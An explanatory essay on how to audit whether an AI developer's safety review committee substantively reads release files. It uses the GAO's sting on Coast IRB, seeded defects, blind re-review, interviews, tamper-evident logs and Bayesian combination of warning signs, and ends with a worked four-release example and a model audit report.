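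The investigators sent the plan to three commercial boards, which they had chosen because the initial paperwork was light. Two of the boards saw the problem, and one of these asked for the results of the animal tests that the plan mentioned, which didn't exist. Its manager later said she had worried about infection and sepsis. The other asked for the surgeon's diagram of the incisions and about the timing and location of the tests. A member of that board called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board" and said the board had voted unanimously to reject it. The investigators couldn't answer the two boards' questions and withdrew the plan from both.

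The third board, Coast IRB, approved the study by seven votes to none. Its minutes describe the gel as "probably very safe". The board never asked to see the animal tests, and it accepted a claim that the FDA had already cleared the device, though a search of the agency's public database would have shown that this was false.

Coast's record would have done reasonably well on several indicators. The full board considered the study, and a doctor on the board asked the pertinent question of whether the FDA clearance was real. The board approved the study on a condition, the company revised its documents, and the board voted again. But the condition was that the consent form be readable at the level of a ten-year-old, so the company changed only the wording. Nobody pursued the doctor's question. According to the subcommittee's chairman, the doctor had told his colleagues by email that a lack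 of FDA approval "won't affect my recommendation", which is close to rubber-stamping. The board's chair admitted that she had voted without reading the whole plan.

The FDA had already sent Coast a warning letter about its review process in March 2008, according to The Scientist's *FDA censures lax IRB*. Coast routinely voted within 48 hours of receiving a study, and it sent out coupons for a free review. It was also listed as the reviewing board for more than 70 federal research agreements and advertised a "triple check" for quality. When Congress asked about the approval four or five months later, Coast's staff worked out within a few hours that the whole study was a sham.

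Coast complained in Applied Clinical Trials' *Coast IRB Tells Congressional Committee Sting Operation Was Illegal and Harmful* that the GAO had singled it out without any proof of a crime. Its chief executive, Daniel Dueber, told BioWorld that boards had no duty to check applicants' credentials. He has a point, because none of the three boards questioned the forged license. The boards also received slightly different files. Kutz testified that his team gave the false FDA clearance to only one board, and that could have reassured Coast's members. But the doctor's email suggests that the clearance didn't affect his vote, and the other boards objected to the study itself, not the credentials.

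Dueber also asked why the GAO had tested only three boards and not 40 or 50, which is a good objection to any general claim about the industry. Even if the three had been a random sample, one approval out of three would be consistent with an approval rate anywhere from about 1% to 91% across all boards. Adil Shamoo, a professor at the University of Maryland, told The Scientist's *Trial safety lacking, says GAO* that a million people would be at risk if 10% of boards were bad, but this test can't establish that share. The test is much better evidence about Coast, because the other two boards had shown that a competent reader would object to this plan.

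The FDA put Coast's operations on hold. In April 2009 the company announced that it would close, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*. In 2023, GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* still called for action to examine whether such boards are effective.

### Planting defects in a safety report

An AI developer can run a seeded test on its own committee by having someone outside the reviewed team plant a defect and record it in a sealed list. The tester opens the list after the committee decides but before anything launches.

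What the test can reveal depends on the planted defect. Anyone who reads the virology chapter might notice a paragraph that names the wrong model, but it takes some expertise to notice that an evaluation scored refusals as wrong answers. To check whether the reviewers have any power, the tester can follow what happens after they report the defect. Testers also need some files without planted defects, because otherwise a committee that objects to everything would get a perfect score.

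Suppose an inattentive committee finds 20% of planted defects and a careful one finds 80%. The tester plants an odd number of defects, *n*, and calls the committee careful if it finds more than half of them. An inattentive committee then passes by luck with probability

P(error) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where *k* runs from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* defects out of *n*. A careful committee fails by bad luck with the same probability, because 20% and 80% are equally far from one half.

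| Defects planted | Needed to pass | Chance of misjudging the committee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 2 | 10% |
| 5 | 3 | 6% |
| 7 | 4 | 3% |
| 9 | 5 | 2% |

Seven planted defects are enough to keep both errors below 5%. That is far fewer than the 74 consecutive approvals needed to rule out a 4% refusal rate, because a planted defect guarantees there was something to find. Smaller differences take more defects to detect. With the same limit on errors, it takes 28 to tell a committee that finds 50% of defects from one that finds 80%.

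The calculation treats every defect as a separate trial, which is wrong if all seven are in one file, because a reviewer who never opens it misses them all. If the correlation between any two defects in a file is 0.5, seven provide about as much information as 1.75 independent ones (7/(1 + 6 × 0.5)). They could still show whether the committee read that file. Judging the committee's habits requires defects spread over several reviews, and a developer with four major releases a year would need almost two years to plant seven at one per release. Adding minor releases or practice files could speed this up, though colleagues will soon notice if a file describes a model that doesn't exist.

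Planted defects deceive colleagues and waste some of their time. The deception is easier to defend if the company tells reviewers that tests will happen, without saying when, and uses the results to judge the process rather than to punish a reviewer for one miss. Coast's closure shows why people might otherwise fight such a test or try to find out the answers. The tester must also avoid harming anyone outside the test. The GAO's investigators didn't apply for federal research money with their fake study, partly because doing so might have displaced a genuine applicant.

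The greatest danger of planting a defect in a release review is that nobody removes it. If a planted score of 31% hides a real score of 36%, the model could ship without a safeguard it needs. Two people should hold the sealed list of planted defects, and the launch system should block the release until both confirm that the true text has been restored. The list also prevents evaluators from passing off a real mistake as part of the test.

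The test mostly takes experts' time. If a realistic defect takes two days to design (an invented figure), seven would take about three working weeks. A committee could defeat the test by learning which files contain defects, so the company should log who opens the list of those files and occasionally change who writes the defects.

### A second panel that doesn't know the result

Blind re-review avoids the deception. After the first committee decides, the company picks some releases at random and gives the original submissions to a second panel, without the first committee's comments or verdict. The second panel should start before the public launch, because otherwise its members will know that the first committee approved the release.

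The two lists can also be used to estimate how many problems both panels missed. If the first panel finds *a* problems, the second finds *b*, and *m* appear on both lists, the total is roughly *ab*/*m*. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Suppose the first panel finds six serious problems and the second finds eight, with four in common. The estimated total is 12, so the first panel found about half of them. The two panels together found ten, which leaves about two that both missed.

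The formula assumes that the panels work independently and that all problems are equally easy to spot. Some real problems are easier to spot than others, so both panels tend to find the obvious ones, which makes the estimated total too low. The formula also can't detect a blind spot that the panels share. If nobody on either panel understands virology, the panels may agree perfectly and both be wrong, which planted defects can expose.

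A single disagreement between panels doesn't prove that the first one was careless. Goldberg and colleagues found that people judging the quality of the same NeurIPS review disagreed 28% to 32% of the time, about as often as reviewers disagree about papers. Stronger evidence of carelessness is a serious defect that the first panel never mentioned and, when shown it, agrees it should have caught.

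### Interviews and logs that reviewers can't edit

A 15-minute conversation can test whether an approver understood the file, which may still be uncertain after twenty written comments. Within a few days of the decision, someone who knows the file asks each approver a few questions, which they answer without looking at it. The questions might include what the weakest evidence was, which result would have made them refuse approval, and why they asked about the refusals. At least one answer should come from a part of the file that the summary doesn't cover.

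In interviews after the GAO's test, the manager who feared sepsis could explain her objection months later, whereas Coast's chair conceded that she hadn't read the whole plan. Interviewers should still allow for lapses of memory, since a careful reader may forget whether a score was 31% or 34%. Fluent people also do better in interviews than shy ones, and an interview can't show whether anyone would have listened to an objection.

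The Deloitte and BF Borgers cases suggest what a trustworthy log needs. It should take the time from a central server, not the user's computer, and keep records for years instead of six months. Each reviewer should sign with something a colleague can't borrow, such as a physical security key, because a username was enough at BF Borgers. Someone outside the reviewed team should control the system. The company can also send an outside party a short code computed each day from the contents of the records. Editing an old entry changes the code, so it no longer matches the outside party's copy.

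Even with a good log, the company still needs interviews or planted defects to learn whether anyone was thinking.

### Should developers publish the targets?

If a developer announces that every committee must ask three questions per 10,000 words, every committee will ask three. Keeping the test secret makes the count informative for longer and spares honest reviewers from asking questions for show. ICML's trap depended on secrecy because reviewers who knew about the hidden instructions could have removed them. Now that the method is public, ICML will probably need a new one.

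But staff often discover what management is counting, and a secret target is easy to change after the results come in. A company that privately expected 80% of planted defects to be found could decide that 40% was good enough, and no outsider would know. Deloitte tried to keep quiet about the clocks, but auditors found the loophole without any help, and some could later plead a lack of clear direction.

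Secrecy is most justified for details that would help someone cheat on the next test, and least justified for rules and past results. ICML told its reviewers what the ban was and hid only how it would catch violators. A developer could similarly publish the definition of each indicator, the number of defects it planted over the past year, the share that reviewers found, and a few defects it no longer uses. It would keep secret which files it will test next and what it will plant. An outside auditor who has seen the sealed lists could confirm the published numbers without revealing the next test.

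Publishing numerical targets for questions, reading time or rejections is unwise, because reviewers can easily meet them without reading the file. A target for finding planted defects is safer, since the easiest way to meet it is to read the file.

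## Combining the indicators when there are few releases

If a company releases four major models a year, there are only four major reviews a year to study, so a chance event such as one reviewer's sick leave can look like a trend.

Surgeons perform far more operations than AI developers release models, but often still too few for their death rates to show whether their surgery is acceptable. *Individual surgeon mortality rates* (Harrison, Drake and colleagues, 2016) examined the death rates that Britain's health service publishes for each surgeon. The median colon cancer surgeon had 55 cases over three years, and about 3% of patients died within 90 days. If a surgeon's true death rate were three times as high, it would be detected from the published figures only about 20% of the time. Detecting it 90% of the time would require more than 200 operations. Harrison and colleagues conclude that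 a normal-looking death rate isn't reliable evidence of acceptable surgery. At four releases a year, an AI developer would need almost 14 years to reach 55 releases.

There are also too few releases for a standard audit sample. A sampling table from the US housing department's inspector general, HUD OIG (2024), sets minimum samples of 25 to 65 items for a large population, depending on how demanding the test is. Some auditors accept far fewer. Wolters Kluwer's *Sampling theory* gives two as the customary sample for a control that operates monthly. But by the formula used earlier for a run of approvals, two successes out of two are compatible with a failure rate of up to 78%.

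### Counting something smaller than a release

Harrison and colleagues recommend measuring outcomes that occur often, and analysing rare ones mainly for whole hospitals. An analyst of release reviews can similarly pool refusals over several years and count smaller units for everything else. Each substitute requires an assumption:

| Unit | What the analyst assumes | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
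| Minor releases | The committee treats them like major ones | It sensibly spends ten minutes on a price change |
| Sections of a file | Attention to one section says little about the next | One rushed afternoon affects all twelve |
| Reviewers | Each forms a separate opinion | Everyone waits for the chair's |
| Comments | Each is a separate sign of attention | One talkative member writes most of them |

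Suppose an analyst codes the comments in four reviews as specific or generic, and each review has 150 comments. If the correlation between any two comments in a review is only 0.1, the 150 comments carry about as much information as nine independent ones (the correction is the same as for planted defects), and all 600 carry about as much as 38. Minor releases are limited for a different reason, since even a thousand of them wouldn't show how the committee handles a dangerous model.

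### Three signs and one deadline

Bayes' rule combines several indicators from a single review. In its odds form, it is

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

Suppose an analyst initially puts the chance of a rubber stamp at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The review then shows three warning signs: too little reading time, no specific questions and no changes beyond wording. Each sign appears in 60% of rubber stamps and 20% of substantive reviews, so each has a likelihood ratio of 3. (All these figures are invented.)

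The analyst can multiply the ratios if the signs are independent, meaning that one sign doesn't make another more likely among rubber stamps or among substantive reviews. The joint ratio is then 27, the odds become 6.75, and the chance of a rubber stamp rises to 87%.

But suppose instead that a short deadline always produces all three signs, and that they never appear without one. The deadline was short in 60% of rubber stamps and 20% of substantive reviews. An analyst who sees three signs has then learned only that the deadline was short, so the joint ratio is still 3. Among 1,000 approvals, the two cases look like this:

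| | Rubber stamps with all three signs | Substantive reviews with all three signs | Joint ratio | Chance of a rubber stamp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent signs | 43 of 200 | 6 of 800 | 27 | 87% |
| One shared cause | 120 of 200 | 160 of 800 | 3 | 43% |

Real cases probably fall in between. If the second and third signs each add a ratio of 1.5, the result is 63%.

A short deadline may be the reason nobody examined the file, but it doesn't excuse the committee. When the patent examiners studied by Frakes and Wasserman had less time, their searches, rejections and grants all changed. Because these changes share a cause, counting them as three separate signs of carelessness would overstate the evidence.

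Fenton and Neil (2021), in *Calculating the Likelihood Ratio for Multiple Pieces of Evidence*, give an example with a DNA match (likelihood ratio 100) and an eyewitness (likelihood ratio 5). If the two are independent, the joint ratio is 500. If the witness already knows about the match, and so is more likely to identify the suspect whether or not he is guilty, the joint ratio is 300. A second reviewer who reads a colleague's comments before writing their own is much like that witness.

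The same example also shows that evidence can count for more when it goes against what we would expect. If a witness knows about the match and still fails to recognize the suspect, the joint ratio falls to about 14, compared with about 56 if the witness doesn't know. Similarly, good questions from reviewers who had only one afternoon are probably better evidence of a substantive review than the same questions from reviewers who had a month.

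Multiplying the probabilities of dependent events as if they were independent has done serious harm in court. When Sally Clark, an English solicitor, was accused of killing her two babies, a medical witness put the probability that both had died naturally at one in 73 million (Mortera and Dawid, 2008, *Probability and evidence*). He had squared the estimated chance of one such death, ignoring anything about a family that could make a second death more likely after a first. Mortera and Dawid use the case to introduce the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the probability of the evidence if someone is innocent with the probability that they are innocent given the evidence. These two kinds of probability also differ in the independent case above, where only 0.8% of substantive reviews show all three signs, but a review that shows them has a 13% chance of being substantive.

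### How to spot a shared cause

Some indicators overlap by definition. If reviewers made no comments, no changes could have resulted from comments, so the absence of such changes adds no information. Review rate and question density both depend on the number of new words, so a mistake in that number distorts both.

For other pairs, the analyst can add the signs one at a time. Before adding the lack of questions, they estimate how often a careful reviewer *with this little time* would ask none. If the answer is "usually", the lack of questions should get a ratio close to 1. It also helps to list possible causes, such as a deadline, an absent expert or a change of logging software, and check when each occurred.

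Past reviews can show whether two signs tend to occur together, but the analyst has to compare reviews done with similar care. Even if the signs are independent among careful reviews and among careless ones, they will occur together more often than chance when the two groups are mixed, because careless reviews have more of both. With the invented figures, two such signs would coincide in 10.4% of all approvals, compared with 7.8% if they were unrelated across the whole mixture. A fairer check uses only reviews that were probably careful, such as those in which the reviewers found a planted defect.

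Most developers will have too few releases for that, so a cautious analyst can group the signs by likely cause and count only the strongest in each group. Short reading times, few questions and few changes might all come from reviewers having too little time, while ignored objections and lapsed conditions suggest that reviewers had too little power.

### Four reviews read by a prosecutor and a defender

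An invented company's five-person committee reviewed four models in one year:

| | February | May | August | November |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What is new | First model to need biological safeguards | Faster version of February's model | Works with more software tools | First model over the cyber threshold |
| New words | 40,000 | 6,000 | 15,000 | 45,000 |
| Reviewers' total hours | 30 | 5 | 9 | 11 |
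| Questions (specific ones) | 26 (18) | 3 (1) | 7 (4) | 5 (4) |
| Changes reviewers caused | 9, including a new filter | None | 2 disclosures | 1 disclosure |
| Outcome | Deferred, then approved | Approved | Approved | Approved with three conditions due after launch |
| Time to judge | 6 days | 1 day | 3 days | 1 day |

The case for a rubber stamp rests mainly on the November approval. The model was at least as dangerous as February's and its file was longer, but the committee spent little more than a third as many hours on it and asked a fifth as many questions. The five members spent eleven hours in total, an average of 2 hours 12 minutes each, which is enough to read about 70% of the new text at an ordinary pace. They had one day with the complete evidence and postponed every condition until after launch. Perhaps the February deferral annoyed the company's executives, and the committee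 learned not to defer a release again.

A defender would reply that after February the evaluators also knew what the committee would ask, so they answered it in the file. The reviewers say they commented on drafts in October, before the official log began. Together, these would explain the fewer hours, questions and changes in November, and why one day was enough at the end, so those four signs should count as one. The defender would add that the conditions concern monitoring of real use, which can't start before launch, and that the May and August reviews aren't suspicious because those models were routine.

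These two stories give contradictory reasons for the short comment log, so combining them into one account would be a mistake. In *Modelling competing legal arguments using Bayesian model comparison and averaging*, Neil, Fenton and colleagues (2019) describe how to model rival legal arguments separately before comparing or averaging them. An analyst without their software can still write out both stories and look for a record whose contents would differ depending on which story is true.

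The October drafts are such a record. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they contain at least ten specific comments from reviewers if the defender's story is true, and a 5% chance if the prosecutor's is. An analyst who starts at even odds and finds those comments should put the chance that the prosecutor is right at about 5%. If the drafts exist but don't contain them, that chance rises to about 90%. A more accurate count of November's hours would change the estimate much less, because a low number is likely under both stories. If the company deleted the drafts, the analyst should look for emails or interview the reviewers before concluding anything from the missing drafts.

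It also helps to check whether the committee missed anything. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022) discusses medical workers suspected of murdering patients. Investigators in these cases may not know whether any murder took place, so they must first consider whether the deaths could plausibly have had other causes. For the November model, an outside expert's list of open questions would help. A serious gap in the file would support the prosecutor. A sound file would make five questions look more reasonable, though the committee might have approved a bad file just as readily.

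### Choosing a comparison

The company could set a fixed standard, such as five hours of review per 10,000 new words, although the choice of five would be arbitrary. February, May and August would pass, with 7.5, 8.3 and 6 hours, and November would fail with 2.4. Fixed limits work better for events that are hard to justify at all, such as an unconditional approval given before the last test result arrives.

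Comparing how the same reviewers treat easy and hard releases avoids the need for such a number. For example, one committee might spend 14 hours on every release, while another spends 3, 5, 12 and 28 hours as the models become newer and riskier. The second committee has a lower average (12 hours), but its record is better evidence of substantive review because it responded to something about the models. The first committee might hold the same two meetings every time.

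With only four releases, even a perfect match between review hours and risk could be luck. If the two were unrelated, the hours would still follow the order of risk one time in 24. The committee in the dossier spent more hours as risk rose from May to August to February, but November didn't fit this pattern, so the October drafts matter a lot.

Reviewers could also spend longer on a release only because of its label. The US Patent Office allots extra hours to applications in complex fields before the examiner has read them, and a committee may likewise book a longer meeting because someone has marked a model "high risk". Extra time is a more convincing sign of substantive review when reviewers spend it on a section whose evidence turns out to be weak, since they could learn that only by examining it.

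Comparing reviewers on the same release removes the effect of differences between files. Suppose the log shows that a security specialist accounted for seven of the eleven hours spent on the November file and asked all four specific questions. A defender of the approval can argue that the right person did the work, and a critic can argue that the other four signatures add almost nothing. Both could be correct, in which case the company should describe the approval as one person's review rather than a committee's.

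A developer's own past is usually a better comparison than another developer, because companies differ in what they call a release and how they log time. The choice of comparison can change the result a lot, as research on patent examiners shows. Frakes and Wasserman describe an earlier study by Lemley and Sampat that compared different examiners and found that grant rates kept rising with experience. When Frakes and Wasserman followed the same examiners over time, grant rates rose and then fell. Examiners who stay for many years may differ from those who leave, so comparing veterans with newcomers could be misleading.

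New members, better templates and new logging software can also distort a comparison with the past. The analyst should list such changes before looking at the numbers, because an excuse for any decline is easy to find afterwards.

### The cost of false alarms

Suppose an analyst checks five indicators and sets each limit so that only 5% of careful reviews would break it. Four reviews in a year involve 20 checks. If the indicators are independent, a careful committee has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm that year. Shared causes lower that chance, but they also make false alarms occur together, which makes them look more convincing.

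Reviewers who expect their approvals to be flagged will start writing their records to satisfy the analyst. Fogarty, Beasley and Prawitt (2020), in *Perspectives on Management Review Controls*, report 32 interviews with finance staff at eight public companies and with their auditors. The interviews covered managers' reviews of subjective figures, such as the estimated value of an asset. Finance staff complained that detailed records of a judgment led to more questions, which required still more records. Some said this distracted them from running the business. Bodies linked to auditors and finance executives funded the study, which didn't include the regulators' side. Most interviewees still believed that the underlying law had improved financial reporting.

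According to MACPA's *How much Is 'enough'?*, US regulators responded to similar complaints by encouraging companies to ask their auditors why they wanted particular documents, and by reminding managers that they must be able to support their own assessments. AI reviewers could reasonably ask an analyst why they want another form.

False alarms can also delay a launch without making it safer. A two-week delay helps if someone uses it to repeat a test, fix a safeguard or read a neglected section. If the committee only rereads the same pages and signs again, customers wait for no benefit, perhaps while using an older model with weaker safeguards.

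An analyst should require stronger evidence of a rubber stamp before taking more disruptive action. If missing a rubber stamp would be 20 times as bad as a false alarm, acting is worthwhile once the probability of a rubber stamp exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. A 15-minute interview takes so little time that almost any real doubt justifies it. Delaying a launch by a month requires much stronger evidence, unless the release could cause severe or irreversible harm.

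Some companies in the study by Fogarty and colleagues reduce the paperwork by inviting auditors to watch the meetings where managers make these judgments. An AI developer could do the same, although reviewers may be more careful when an auditor is in the room.

### What an internal auditor could report

A numerical score would hide the most important uncertainty, which is how strongly the signs depend on each other. The same three signs can imply a probability of 43% or 87% depending on how strong that relationship is, and four reviews are too few to measure it. A score that averages the indicators is worse, because long reading hours could offset the fact that approval was given before the last test.

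The auditor could instead grade the evidence that the review was substantive as strong, partial or weak, and give reasons. The auditor should state their own confidence separately, since someone who has seen only the final comment log knows less than someone who has read the drafts and interviewed the reviewers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes graded "AI Assurance Levels" for outside audits of AI developers, and an internal report could likewise state how much assurance it provides.

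For the November model, the report might read:

> **We grade the support for a substantive review as partial, with low confidence.** The security specialist examined the cyber evidence and asked four specific questions, one of which led to a disclosure. We found no evidence that the other four approvers read most of the new material. Reviewers say they commented on drafts in October, but we have not yet received those drafts. We would raise the grade to strong if the drafts contain specific comments from several reviewers, and lower it to weak if they do not.

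The auditor should send this to the board with the committee's reply attached, and name who must produce the drafts and by when.
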